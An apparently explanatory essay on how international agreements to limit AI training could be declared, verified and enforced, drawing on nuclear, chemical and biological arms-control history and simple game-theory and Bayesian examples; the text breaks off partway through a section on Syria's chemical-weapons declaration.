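# Verifying and Enforcing Arms-Control Agreements on AI, and the Limits of Self-Declaration

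## What an arms-control agreement on AI would contain

In arms control, states agree to limit their military capabilities, usually on the understanding that a rival will accept the same limit. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for any agreement to control the "research, development, production, fielding, or employment" of weapons, certain features or uses of weapons, or their delivery systems.

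Arms-control agreements take many forms. Through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states try to stop a technology from spreading. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outlaw making and stockpiling the weapons but don't restrict the technology behind them. New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed nuclear weapons but capped their number. Other agreements cover only what armies do in war. An agreement also doesn't have to be a binding treaty. Governments limit exports of certain missiles through the informal Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Cold War superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons even though they had no formal agreement to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that such restraint is the exception, and that most of the time states compete in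 military technology with no agreed limits.

Proposals to extend arms control to artificial intelligence (AI) range from promises about a single military use to complete draft treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present one such draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that most of the measures are slight variants of the same few approaches.

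### The five parts of an agreement

An arms-control agreement on AI has five parts: consent, a rule, declarations, verification and enforcement. States consent to a rule that sets what they must or must not do. Each party declares what it has or does that the rule covers. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party follows the rule, and enforcement is what the other parties impose on one that breaks it.

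*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle, repeated at a chosen interval, in which one party makes a declaration, another verifies it, and the finding may lead to enforcement. The paper borrows two terms from computer security. The "prover" is the party whose compliance is in question, and the "verifier" is the party that checks it. The prover may be a government or a private company, and the verifier may be a rival government or an international body.

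The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has all five parts. States consent by joining, and 191 have done so. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built nuclear weapons; North Korea joined, left, and built them too. The rule is that states with nuclear weapons must not hand them over or help others make them, and other states must not acquire them. The declaration is a report that each state without nuclear weapons makes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on its nuclear material and facilities, under terms it has agreed separately with the agency. To verify the reports, IAEA inspectors compare them with what they find on site. As Baker and colleagues explain, the agency refers cases of apparent non-compliance to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council, and leaves enforcement to them.

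The parts of an agreement also constrain one another, since disagreement over verification can narrow what the agreement bans. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but each inspection also gave the visitors an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, not technical calculations. The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection, and so in effect banned only what they could agree to check.

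### Weights, training and compute

A present-day AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to whatever a user types in. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Developers set them through an automated process called training, which adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples the developers supply.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work of building and running a model into stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower data, adapts the model to a purpose with much less computation. Inference is running the finished model, for example to produce a travel plan that a user requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the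 model or train it further without asking the original developer.

The chips that do most of this work are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar devices, built to carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers wire thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling.

Engineers measure the amount of calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, the kind that models use. Speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would take one H100 about 32 years at full speed. A thousand H100s at half speed would finish it in a little over three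 weeks.

A compute threshold is a level of compute above which a rule applies. Negotiators can set it in total operations, which covers training runs, or in operations per second, which covers clusters capable of such runs. They would also have to specify how to count operations. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the number actually performed and the equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, so a developer could not reduce the count by switching to a lower-precision format.

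### Four things an agreement could limit

An agreement to limit AI could cover training runs, finished models, uses of models, or weapons that contain AI. A rule on one of these may not limit the other three.

Most of the recent technical work concerns training runs. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, states would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights by learning, including fine-tuning. Earlier arms-control treaties also set numerical caps. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a cap below what the naval powers already had, and they scrapped dozens of capital ships. The draft's cap is also below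 what states already have, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

A rule on finished models would be based on what they can do. Baker and colleagues give examples: developers might have to test their most capable models for risks to international security, or hold back from large-scale deployment while a model poses risks that nobody can manage. Such a rule addresses the actual worry more directly than a limit on training compute, but the tests begin only after the model exists, when someone could already copy its weights. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

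Other rules restrict how people use a model, not the model itself. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The accord doesn't limit what either country may train. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for restricting purpose. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but doesn't limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre consider it a success so far. But software in a command system gives an outsider much less to examine than a laser weapon, which is a physical object.

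An agreement could also cover weapons that contain AI. Diplomats most often discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that a general prohibition could work, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI, which makes "no AI" a less clear rule than "no gas". They suggest that states might regulate features visible from outside, such as size, weight or payload. A compute threshold would help little because, as Baker and colleagues note, small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military task.

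### The reference case

A single example makes the difficulties easier to compare: two rival states agree to declare every training run above a compute threshold. The essay in War on the Rocks analyzes a similar case between the United States and China. It describes the case as deliberately demanding and warns against using it as a model for direct implementation, since a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. No such treaty exists. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Washington and Beijing have agreed on further talks and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

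Filled in along the lines of that essay, the five parts would look like this:

- Consent: both governments join, and each binds its own laboratories, cloud companies and cluster operators through national law.
- Rule: neither state starts a run above the threshold, or lets a company start one, without declaring it first and accepting monitoring.
- Declaration: each state reports a planned run in advance. How much the report must contain is open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues would ask for all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
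- Verification: a joint secretariat compares tamper-evident records of chip use with inventories of chips. Where something looks wrong it asks for managed access, meaning an inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield unrelated secrets.
- Enforcement: the two states settle beforehand which breaches count as serious and what follows from them.

Under this agreement, either state may train a model as large as it can afford, provided that it gives notice, so each gets warning of what the other is training. The essay concedes that this is weaker than a limit on capability, but suggests it could still make surprise less damaging. It is a simple example because it requires openness, and a state breaks it by hiding a training run, misdescribing one or shutting out the monitors. Each side therefore needs to know that the other's declared runs were as described and that there were no others.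 Baker and colleagues organise their whole scheme around these two requirements, with six layers of checks ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes.

### Keeping the rule and reducing the danger

Even if those checks worked perfectly, they would show that both states keep the rule, but not whether the rule makes anyone safer. Baker and colleagues say that even solid proof that a developer used fewer than a given number of operations needs a separate analysis of whether that number has much to do with the risk. The 1963 treaty had the same gap, since a state that moved its nuclear tests underground complied fully.

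The gap could be wide for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, surveys existing thresholds, including those in the European Union's AI Act, and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer can match the capability of a leading model while staying under a training threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend more compute when the model runs, which requires no extra training. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that tries many answers or reasons at length before replying. In the reference case, a state could use this extra compute at inference without having anything to declare.

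Better algorithms have a similar effect, since they let developers get more capability from the same amount of training. Scher and colleagues expect this and would also restrict some AI research, which is far more intrusive than counting operations. They favour a compute threshold because compute is relatively easy to define and measure. That seems a fair defence of using compute as a stand-in for danger, so long as the parties can revise the threshold. Both the draft by Scher and colleagues and the paper by Baker and colleagues provide for revision.

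Even with a well-chosen threshold, each of the two states would face hard questions about the other: why a rival that nobody can compel should join the agreement or stay in it, how much weight to give the rival's own list of training runs as evidence, and what an inspector can check when the agreement limits software.

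## Why states join only by choice, and how they leave

A state takes on treaty duties only by consenting to them, so no government or court can order it into an agreement on AI. It can usually leave, too. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rules on joining and leaving. Courts apply much of it as general law, even to states that never joined it.

### Signature, ratification and exit

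A state normally joins an arms-control treaty in two steps. Its government first signs the treaty, which approves the text and signals that the state means to join. The state then ratifies it, usually after its legislature has agreed, and so consents to be bound. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must vote in favour. Until a signatory ratifies, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires only that it not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even that duty by making clear that it will not join.

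A treaty enters into force only when enough states, or the right ones, have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors at the time. The United States and China signed but never ratified, India and Pakistan never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. Drafters of a wide AI treaty would have to choose between naming indispensable states, each of which could then stop the treaty from starting, and risking that it starts without the countries that train the largest models.

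A state may join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone. It may not do so if the treaty forbids the reservation or if the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they promised only not to use these weapons first. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the landmine convention, both from the 1990s, allow no reservations to their articles.

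A party may leave on the terms set in the treaty, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their permission. Such an exit clause weakens a treaty, but many governments would probably not join without one.

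### Duties without consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. If the United States and China agreed to declare their large training runs, their agreement would not require any other country to do the same.

Customary law is an exception. When states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, the resulting rule binds all of them, except perhaps a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants binds every army in this way, whatever weapon it uses. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the related point that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. No customary rule sets a compute threshold, because states have no general practice of limiting their training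 runs.

The Security Council can also impose duties on states. Members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's binding decisions, so even these duties rest on earlier consent. In 2004 the Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and after the 1991 Gulf War it ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes. But such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council therefore cannot impose a limit on AI that the United States or China rejects.

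### Why each state races

Even a government that would like everyone to slow down may have a reason to race. The table below shows why, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two rival states each decide whether to keep an agreed limit on AI (restrain) or ignore it (race). Each cell gives State A's payoff, then State B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

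| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A gets one point more by racing in either case, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty removes the dilemma only if it changes the payoffs.

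A penalty is one way to change the payoffs. If the penalty for racing exceeds 1 point, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. When detection is uncertain, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1 point. A penalty of just over 2 points is enough if the other side catches half of all violations, but it must exceed 10 if the other side catches only one in ten.

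Suppose instead that sanctions apply only to a state that races alone, and cut its payoff from 4 to 2. Each state's best reply is then to match the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Verification can help here, because evidence that B is complying gives A a reason to comply too. In the original table the same evidence would not help, because A gains by racing even when it is certain that B will restrain.

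Repetition can also sustain restraint. Suppose the two states face the choice every year, and any cheating leads both to race from then on. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Steady restraint brings 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating brings 4 once and 1 a year afterwards, worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is one third or more. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* years, the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1/3. For five years, *d* would have to be about 0.8, so an agreement with slow detection holds only among very patient governments.

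This last argument holds only if there will be later rounds in which a rival can respond. President Donald Trump seems to doubt that there will be. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters in November 2026, using his administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A leader who expects one side to gain a permanent lead has little reason to fear later retaliation. But a government that thinks the winner might lose control of its own system could value racing alone at less than 3, and would then restrain if it trusted the other side to do the same. Much of the disagreement over whether an AI treaty is possible is about which of these tables is right. The fear that inspectors would learn secrets also lowers what a state gets from mutual restraint.

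### How states have left

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspectors questioned its 1992 declaration, it gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other parties disputed this reasoning, but they have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. The Security Council imposed no penalty that year. It imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty only after the country tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

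North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon almost four years after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that left an AI agreement could move much faster if it already had the chips. With a thousand H100s, it would need only weeks to reach the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues. Its rivals would have to rely on the notice period for nearly all their warning, and three months might be too short for a rival that had dismantled its own clusters.

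The landmine convention lost five members for a different reason. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect six months later, between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. In the payoff table, each judged that it was restraining alone and moved from 0 to 1. The five followed the convention's rules for leaving, but under those rules a withdrawal by a party at war cannot take effect until the conflict ends. Ukraine, which could not leave because of that clause, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, and other parties disputed its right to do so.

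New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either side having withdrawn. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data, though it said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. An expiry date may suit an AI agreement, because compute thresholds quickly become outdated, but it also lets either side end the agreement by not renewing it.

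### Fewer signatures on military AI

In the week that New START expired, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military use of AI. Of the 85 states present, 35 signed a non-binding declaration of principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries.

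Support had been wider at the start. About 60 states, including both the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also issued its own declaration on military AI there, which included "human accountability" and, as Sterling reported for Reuters, invited all states to join in setting norms. About 60 states backed the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Signing any of these documents created almost no legal obligations for a government. The decline in support since then suggests that weaker wording will not always bring in the major powers.

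### Consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

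The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. An expert group had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument but left its legal nature open. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026).

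*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in its last days. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday it proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the protocol for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two on Saturday morning the text still called for negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

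Løvold's publisher, Lex International, advocates a treaty. He blames Washington as well as Moscow. Farge's report for Reuters supports much of his account. It describes hours of argument over a few words and how Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the parties now have a mandate to write an instrument, which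 they lacked before, but any state that dislikes the result can still block it in 2028.

Consensus gives a state more power than the principle of consent does. Each state chooses which of the convention's protocols to accept, so Russia could have let the others write a new one and then declined to join. The consensus rule also let Russia stop them from writing one within the convention.

The other states could negotiate elsewhere, and some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider it. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations in a resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. The landmine convention came about this way in the 1990s, after Canada and like-minded governments took the subject out of the consensus talks. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty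 on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably have stronger terms but leave out some of the countries most advanced in building these weapons.

### The Call for Control

A broader initiative began in September 2026, when the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal about the most capable AI models. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

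- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

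Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the appeal, according to its launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two of them are Finnish, and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed as president of the European Commission. The countries represented include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France are missing, and that the appeal creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody.

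Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The two would have similar tasks, but the proposed institution lacks the IAEA's legal basis. IAEA inspectors can enter a country because its government accepted a safeguards agreement, and an AI institution would need a similar treaty before it could verify anything.

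The organisers deliberately avoided asking for a pause in AI development, and Stubb hopes the United States and China will join, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He would prefer a new body within the UN but left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. In November, governments and leading AI companies made a related pledge in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.

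### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far kept to talks and general assurances. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) describes this as a refusal to negotiate limits. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a US-China AI Dialogue and said Washington had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other.

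Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans "always" involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule covers every military decision AI makes, while the second covers only major actions. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi had proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI "under human control". No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

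The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower but better documented. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the White House published the commitment and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. Spoken promises can also bind states. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark over Greenland. But a court would need to know what the two leaders promised and whether they meant it to be legally binding, and neither is clear from the published accounts of Shenzhen.

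Bessent argued that the understanding has nothing to do with competition. If he is right, neither side would gain by letting software launch a major operation alone, and the promise could hold without monitoring. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary. He said that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits exist. That temptation corresponds to the 4 that a side gets by racing alone. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

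### Voluntary texts and binding ones

The clearest advantage of a voluntary text is speed. Støre and Stubb could publish their appeal with 22 names at once because no parliament had to ratify it, whereas the test-ban treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs after thirty years. Voluntary texts can also establish norms. A declared practice can become customary law if enough states follow it and come to regard it as law, and the informal restraint on anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War suggests that rivals sometimes limit themselves without a treaty. Supporters also expect more states to join, since a government risks less by signing a voluntary text than a binding one.

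The record for AI only partly supports the membership argument. Both leading powers joined the Hague text in 2023, but neither joined the A Coruña declaration or the Call for Control, although both texts are non-binding and the Call does not ask for a slowdown. Voluntary texts bind only those that choose to sign, and a signatory can drop its promise without giving notice or reasons. Signing also gives nobody the right to inspect the signatory's laboratories.

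Binding treaties can't stop a determined state from leaving either, as North Korea showed, but they do add procedure. The five countries that left the landmine convention had to give six months' notice, which warned their neighbours. North Korea's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA legal grounds to ask questions years before the first test. A joint statement may be enough for a promise that neither side gains much by breaking. A compute threshold is harder because a state could gain by cheating secretly, and each government would need legal authority to make its own companies accept monitors.

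A binding agreement between the United States and China would avoid the trouble in Geneva because it would need the consent of two governments rather than 128. But every other country, including any that a company might move to, would still be free to train what it likes. The two governments would also have to write an exit clause that requires enough notice for one to restart its own training before the other leaves.

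## What a self-declaration proves, and what it leaves out

A self-declaration is a state's or company's own account of its systems, sites or activities. Most verification starts from one, because inspectors need to know where to go and what they should find there. In the reference case, each state would have to decide how much to trust the other's list of training runs.

### How states file declarations

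*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states' reports to the IAEA must give the amount and location of all their nuclear material. The government files the report even if a private company runs the reactor. The table compares this reporting system with two others and with the reference case.

| Agreement | Who files | What they list | Unit | How often |
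|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Governments without nuclear weapons | Nuclear material at each facility | Grams or kilograms | At the start, then after changes in stock |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All member governments | Weapons, weapons plants, and industrial sites that handle listed chemicals | Tonnes and munitions | Within 30 days of joining, then yearly |
| New START (until 2023) | The United States and Russia | Missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads | Individual items | Every six months, with notices of changes in between |
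| Reference case | The two governments | Training runs above the threshold | FLOP | Before each run |

Nuclear inspectors check these reports much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. Its books should show 105. If the operator measures only 104.2, the plant has 0.8 kilograms unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain the gap, or someone may have taken the material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it wants to detect losses well before they reach that amount.

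### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed sites and measuring what is there. Completeness is harder to test because it depends on what is at every place not on the list.

Suppose a state declares ten data centres, and inspectors find all ten exactly as described. A state with an eleventh, secret data centre could have filed the same list and passed the same ten visits, so the visits can't show that the list is complete, however careful the inspectors are. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as a search of the rest of the country or a count of something that every site needs. Even then, a verifier can only show that a hidden site is less likely.

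Baker found that the IAEA's original system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the states concerned were caught or gave up before they had a weapon. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which a state reports more and inspectors can more easily visit suspect sites. Baker found no known major failure where the protocol is in force, but also few known attempts at serious violations. The agency still relies partly on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

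### What a clean declaration is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Write *C* for "the state is cheating" and *E* for the evidence:

P(*C* given *E*) = P(*E* given *C*) × P(*C*) / [P(*E* given *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*E* given not *C*) × P(not *C*)]

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. The rival then files a declaration that admits no violation. Every complying state would file one, and so would 95% of cheating states. The chance of cheating is now 0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8), or about 19%. The declaration has lowered it by less than one percentage point, because cheating states are almost as likely to file one as complying states.

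Now suppose the government has an independent check that catches 70% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of compliers. The effect is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary states, of which 200 cheat:

| Evidence | Cheats | Compliers | Share who are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean declaration | 190 | 800 | 19% |
| Check finds nothing | 60 | 760 | 7% |
| Check raises an alarm | 140 | 40 | 78% |

The last two rows start from the original 20%. If the government instead runs the check on states that have already filed a clean declaration, the results are almost the same, at 7% and 77%. An alarm is strong evidence but not proof, since 40 of the 180 alarms are for innocent states.

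These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the check can catch any kind of cheat. Suppose instead that half of the cheats break the rule only at sites they left off the list, and that inspectors visit only listed sites. A check that catches 70% of the other half then catches 35% of all cheats, and a state that passes still has a 15% chance of being a cheat. Even if inspectors caught every violation at listed sites and never accused an innocent state, 100 of the 900 states that passed would be cheats, or 11%.

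### Iraq's changing disclosures

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors visited, in buildings that were not on their list.

In April 1991 the Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons programmes. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes but still denied that it was designing a bomb. In September inspectors found documents about the bomb design. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had hidden missiles and chemical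 munitions from inspectors and had secretly destroyed most of them in 1991.

Iraq took longest to admit to its biological weapons. It denied having made any biological agents for war until July 1995, when it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but said that it had never put them in weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Within weeks Iraq acknowledged that it had filled about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and it handed over more than half a million pages of documents. At nearly every stage, Iraq admitted more only after outsiders had obtained evidence of their own.

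In December 2002 Iraq filed a declaration of about 12,000 pages and again denied having banned weapons. The United States called it false and invaded three months later, but investigators found no stockpiles, so the central denial had been true. Iraq could not prove it, partly because it had destroyed the weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records. Its earlier lies had also made cheating seem so likely that another denial could do little to change that.

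### North Korea's 90 grams

In May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel once, in 1990. That is about 1% of the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb.

Inspectors tested this by wiping surfaces in the laboratory and analysing the dust. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the batch was separated. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The make-up of the plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same work.

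North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it declared, but the IAEA could not tell from the samples how much more. Some outside estimates were 10 kilograms or more. American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste, and the IAEA asked to visit them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later gave its first notice of withdrawal from the treaty. The agency had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but it couldn't correct the figure without access to the sites.

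### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on their high-security laboratories and on unusual disease outbreaks, but nobody is responsible for checking the reports.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Moscow filed annual reports from 1987 but left out the offensive programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

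Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, attribute the convention's failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. They also note that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI developers have the same worry about inspections. Western governments suspected a Soviet violation after Sverdlovsk, but the convention gave them no inspectors to send. An AI agreement that relies only on exchanged reports would risk the same problem.

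### Syria's declaration since 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert threatened air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Its government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, coordinated their destruction.

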